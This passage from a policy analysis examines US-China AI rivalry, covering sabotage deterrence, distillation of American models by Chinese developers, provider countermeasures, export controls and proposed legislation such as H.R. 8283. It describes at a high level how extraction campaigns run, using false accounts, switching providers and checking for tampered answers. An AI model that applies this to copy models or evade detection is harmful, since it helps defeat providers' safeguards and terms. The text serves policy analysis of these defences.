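where q is its estimate of the chance that the rival is about to succeed. If losing would be 20 times as bad as the attack and its consequences, a 5% suspicion is enough. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while American analysts mistake this for a push towards superintelligence. Each government would also know that the other might attack on a mistaken suspicion, which gives both a reason to strike first.

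*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the critics by restating the view that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If that is right, the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments should try to make it less likely to escalate. This is a reasonable argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but a much weaker reason to expect that fear of sabotage will keep the peace.

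### When protection looks like preparation

Measures that protect a model from theft can alarm a rival government. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in a way that makes another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Suppose Calder moves Osprey's successor to an isolated, guarded site, perhaps only to keep Brenta from stealing it. Brenta's government can no longer see how the work is going and has lost its easiest ways of disrupting the project. It could reasonably wonder whether Calder's government is preparing to use the new model against Brenta.

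Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that even rumours of hardening AI projects against sabotage could alarm rivals. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, and would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Weak security isn't a good solution either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it would let countries watch each other's projects, but would also let thieves take weights and key secrets. An intruder who can read Calder's training records to check on its progress may be able to copy its methods too. Calder's security staff can't tell from the break-in whether the intruder came to check on progress or to copy methods.

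Rosen and Covino's advice to Washington shows how easily such a cycle could begin. They recommend stronger protection for American models and a dedicated intelligence effort to track foreign computing, models and talent. Both are sensible for a country that expects theft. If Beijing did the same, each government would find it harder to see what the other was doing and would spy harder to make up for it. For responding to a worrying discovery, Rosen and Covino propose tighter export controls and better automated defences, which are much less dangerous than sabotage.

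Inspectors could ease the dilemma if they could confirm how much computing a project used without seeing its code or weights. More modestly, Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host private channels for use in a crisis. A government could use them to ask about a suspicion before acting on it, though they would not reveal what either side was building.

### Who profits from talk of a race

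Some critics think the arms race is partly a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued in 2023 that technology companies cited competition with China to resist regulation. A government that believes it is in a race is more likely to buy models, fund data centres and restrict foreign competitors. In January 2025 Scale AI, which sells to the US military, took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". Wang, who then ran the company, published the MAIM proposal with Hendrycks and Schmidt less than two months later.

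Such talk can also make the race real. If Calder tells its government that Brenta is about to overtake it, the government may spend more and share less, and Brenta's government will notice. In the late 1950s, American politicians similarly warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the warnings had already helped justify an American build-up.

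Anthropic benefits when people believe Mythos is dangerous and valuable, which is a reason to check its claims but not to reject them. The British institute that tested the model doesn't sell it, and the NSA reportedly used it despite a dispute that gave the Defense Department good reason to avoid it. The critics have a stronger case against the word "race", because a government can want a powerful tool, and want to protect it from theft, without believing that whoever builds the best model first will dominate everyone else.

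## Restricting access and deterring copying

Calder can make Osprey harder to copy by checking who its customers are and limiting what they see. Calder's government can punish Brenta, restrict its supply of chips, or negotiate with Brenta's government. Most of these measures also affect people who have copied nothing. The evidence that any of them work is recent and comes mainly from anonymous accounts of delays at two Chinese developers in late 2026.

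### What a provider can do

Calder can look for groups of accounts that behave alike, ask new customers to prove their identity, and close accounts that seem to belong to a collection campaign. Closing them rarely ends the campaign. When Anthropic banned such accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Stricter identity checks make replacements harder to obtain but also put off legitimate small customers.

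These defences delay a copier more than they raise its costs. In the earlier example, ten million answers cost Brenta $400,000. If Calder's defences spoiled nine answers in ten, the same number of usable answers would cost $4 million, which is still little compared with a $300 million training run. For the longer exchanges in the alleged campaigns, the cost would rise to between $20 million and $50 million. That would be a noticeable expense for a start-up, but waiting months for data it wanted in weeks would be a bigger problem.

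Calder can also hide Osprey's reasoning or show only a summary. This withholds the most useful training text, but Plover could make up for some of that loss through reinforcement learning, and Brenta could still use Osprey as a grader. It also means that honest customers pay for reasoning they can't read and can't check how Osprey reached a conclusion before acting on it.

A more aggressive defence is to give suspected copiers worse answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, without telling customers, downgraded the model's responses to requests it suspected of distillation. It reversed the policy on 11 June.

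Secret downgrading is hard on honest users because detectors make many mistakes. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector, almost 50,000 of the 72,500 flagged accounts belonged to legitimate customers. If Calder closes one of these accounts, the customer complains and Calder can correct the error, but a customer who is secretly given weaker answers pays full price and may blame the model. A researcher who unknowingly tests the downgraded service might publish a misleading score.

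Brenta, however, would probably notice. The American agencies' September advisory describes checks that copiers use to see whether a provider has tampered with its answers. The deception could therefore fool honest customers for longer than the companies it is meant to stop. Warning users openly is fairer to customers, but it also helps copiers learn which requests set off the detector.

### Sharing warnings

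One provider's defences do little to stop a copier that can switch to another provider. Anthropic says Z.ai switched when Fable's safeguards hindered it. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation.

The companies share less information than they could because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. An article in Just Security argues that narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will limit them until the government confirms this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave that assurance for cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress put similar protection into law a year later.

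In NSTM-4, its memorandum of April 2026, the White House promised to help companies coordinate, tell them about the tactics and actors involved, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The September advisory partly fulfilled the promise to share information. The promise on accountability is the vaguest, since a government can explore measures indefinitely without adopting any.

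The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in Congress on 22 October, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets no deadline for the standards.

The best evidence that provider defences work comes from a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to its delay. Another said these safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

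The sources are anonymous and might prefer to blame Americans for ordinary engineering problems. But an insider would have little reason to invent the account of Moonshot, which is awkward for the company because it has said that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. If the account is true, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences slowed Moonshot and pushed it towards their competitors.

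### The June order

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone.

The likely reason is that the order depended on citizenship, which an API provider doesn't normally know. Calder can see a customer's payment details and network address, but one Californian customer might employ American, Indian and German engineers who share an account. Blocking whole countries would be easier, and many providers already do it, but that would not exclude foreigners living in the United States. Turning the model off is the only way a provider can be sure of complying immediately.

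The government eased the restrictions in stages. About 100 businesses and federal agencies received access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned to the public around 1 July, after a suspension of about 18 days.

A complete shutdown stops new distillation while it lasts. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Fable for Kimi K3, the order shortened the time Moonshot had to do it. But every paying customer also lost access, as did parts of the NSA. Because the order treated allies and rivals alike, it gave companies in friendly countries a reason to prefer models that Washington can't switch off.

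### Is distillation theft?

Existing law does not clearly treat distillation as theft, though American officials often call it that. The law is clearer about stealing weights. A closed model's weights are a valuable secret, and someone who takes the file without permission can be prosecuted for trade-secret theft, as Linwei Ding was for taking Google's documents. Someone who distils a model, however, takes only answers that the provider chose to send.

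A provider's most obvious claim is breach of contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. But Calder might have to sue Brenta in a foreign court, and a company that bought its access from a reseller could argue that it never accepted Calder's terms. Copyright is of little help because American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright, and providers often give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs.

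Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, but counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. Evidence that a copier used false accounts could therefore greatly strengthen a provider's claim. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind it, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could similarly argue that millions of answers together reveal a secret. But a database contains the quotes themselves, whereas a student model only learns to behave somewhat like its teacher. Just Security calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

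According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, may apply more directly. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, ruling that someone entitled to use a system does not violate it merely by having an improper purpose. The Act therefore probably does not cover a customer who opens an account honestly and then breaks the terms on training. A company that returns under false names after a ban is easier to prosecute, but American courts can do little about defendants who stay in China.

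Distilling a model through false accounts may be illegal because of how the copier gained access, but no settled rule makes training on the model's answers theft. Center for Data Innovation (2026) judges that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, would define a new offence, avoiding the question of theft. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

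The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use false or unauthorised credentials
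- break terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs

Officials could infer a customer's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its requests, and from how much they focus on particular skills. Honest customers' requests can show some of the same patterns.

The bill would require the government to investigate who is responsible and publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then vote on whether to add certain offenders to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts a company's purchases of American goods, software and technology. In the original text, this vote covers only attackers identified after the first assessment, so a company that stopped in time might avoid it. The president could also choose to freeze the American assets of any foreign attacker identified, including for earlier conduct.

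Just Security calls the president's discretion over sanctions a strength, because a president can offer to withhold them if a company stops copying. But a president can also withhold them for unrelated reasons, such as a trade deal.

The definition is broad for a bill aimed mainly at China and Russia. It treats any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", wherever they live, and sets no minimum number of requests. A Dutch student who trained a small model on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms would fit the original wording, but an American student would not. The Center for Data Innovation supports action but wants targeted changes so the bill does not discourage legitimate research.

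The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost the government only $35 million over 2026–2031 and affect very few additional people and entities. It expects the cost to American businesses to be well below $214 million a year. That estimate is reasonable if the government punishes a few small companies, but freezing Alibaba's assets could cost them more. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions could disrupt payments and hosting and create legal problems for American firms that build products on Chinese open-weight models.

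As of early December, there is no sign that either chamber has passed the bill. Huizenga proposed attaching its full text to a larger bill, probably the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In a student article dated 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the unanimous committee vote suggests the idea could survive the change.

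### Listings and sanctions

The government can add companies to the Entity List without the new law. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. But it has not announced that it has listed any Chinese developer for distillation.

Trade policy is probably the main reason the United States has held off blacklisting DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) reported in June that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. By then the United States had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs, and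 according to Just Security, further restrictions are the most serious retaliation available to Beijing.

Listing a company may achieve little. For example, the Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which trailed the frontier by about four months on AISI's separate cyber tasks, and Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude that summer. The listing may still have slowed Z.ai by making chips harder to buy. But a listing does not stop a company from renting American chips in another country, and listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

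The administration has acted against suppliers more readily than against developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), on 23 November the administration added seven South-East Asian companies to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. The October sanctions in the Ding case did not concern distillation either.

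### The November chip rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could avoid American controls on chip exports by renting the same chips in a data centre abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed.

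The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would complete about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in six months.

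Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2.5 took about this much computing. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough computing abroad to train a model of that size without exceeding the limit. Matching the estimate for GPT-5 within the limit would take seven years. The rule does much more to prevent large training runs than to prevent fine-tuning on another model's answers.

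VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan making a similar distinction. He expects defences against distillation to take effect sooner, by hindering a company's updates to its existing models, and limits on computing to have a major effect on its pretraining of new flagships.

The effects on Moonshot could be considerable, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times reports that the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. With yearly releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model were just as close to the frontier at release.

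These are forecasts from anonymous sources, made a week after the rule took effect. Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and the department will consider each request separately. Companies appear to be taking the rule seriously. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

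Much of the burden falls on businesses in other countries. Data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers, and shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally require a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that some chip designers, including Israeli ones, face immediate disruption.

The same rule removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the wider regulation. Stealing weights is still illegal, but this control no longer applies to companies moving their own weights abroad.

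American chip policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, about a hundred times the number of H100s the new limit allows. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The November rule came after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the department as "scrambling" to show it was taking action.

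### Talks with Beijing

At the July talks in Chengdu, the Chinese side defended distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, but said it was open to acting against theft. Beijing could therefore punish account theft or hacking without conceding anything about distillation.

The two governments have made more progress on AI safety. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said he would not slow American development and put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than the lag found in most independent tests.

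Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and Beijing called it coercion and interference (Deutschlandfunk, *Skandal um Nvidia*, 2026). But China's official summary of the meeting didn't mention chip controls (HeadTopics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, 2026). Press accounts describe no agreement on distillation or chips.

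Both sides still have reasons to avoid a break. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Sanctioning a well-known Chinese developer before then could endanger the truce, and Washington may gain more in negotiations by threatening sanctions than by imposing them.

As mentioned earlier, Beijing is considering its own restrictions, which would limit overseas access to China's best models. They would keep foreign competitors from building on Chinese work and could make it harder for outsiders to check Chinese models for traces of American ones. Chinese developers would also lose much of the foreign following they have won by publishing weights.

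### Which measures affect which route

| Measure | Distillation | Theft of weights or code | Building at home | Reuse of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and hidden reasoning | Slow it | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Barring foreign users | Stops new collection while it lasts | No effect | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| Trade-secret prosecution | Uncertain | Works if the thief is within reach | No effect | No effect |
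| H.R. 8283, if Congress passes it | Allows penalties afterwards | Little effect | Slows listed companies that need American goods | Cannot recall downloaded files |
| November chip rule | Limits later training, not collection | Limits large-scale use of a stolen model | Slows large training runs | Limits large-scale retraining |
| Chinese limits on Chinese models | No effect on copying American models | No effect | Little effect | Stop new downloads abroad |

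Only the security measures described earlier do much to prevent the theft of weights. The reuse of open weights is the hardest route to restrict, and it also weakens the defences against distillation, because if one company distils a model and publishes the resulting weights, other companies can build on them. Suppose the defences have a 90% chance of stopping each of six companies, independently. The chance of stopping all six is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

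### Will restrictions speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics of the controls argue that cutting China off gives its companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, which helps Chinese chipmakers improve. Consistent with this argument, Moonshot reportedly plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, although it is also looking for more computing power in Europe, where the American rule also applies.

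However, Beijing was already pursuing substitution a year before the new rule, when it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Extra demand also doesn't increase supply if chipmakers can't produce more. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train V4 on Huawei chips suggests they could not do so reliably at the time.

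Better software can partly make up for a shortage of chips. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that the company says performs as well as models three or four times that size. Outsiders have not yet confirmed this, but a developer with fewer chips has a strong incentive to look for such efficiency gains. If it publishes the method, its competitors can use it too.

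Restrictions on distillation could have a similar effect, because a company that can no longer collect Claude's answers has to build its own practice tasks and graders, which it would need anyway to surpass Claude.

Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones in the near term, while China's AI industry becomes less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. That tradeoff may be acceptable to a government that expects the next two years to matter most, but it is a poor one if the government expects the competition to last for decades, because each Chinese developer that learns to train on domestic chips makes the next American restriction less effective.
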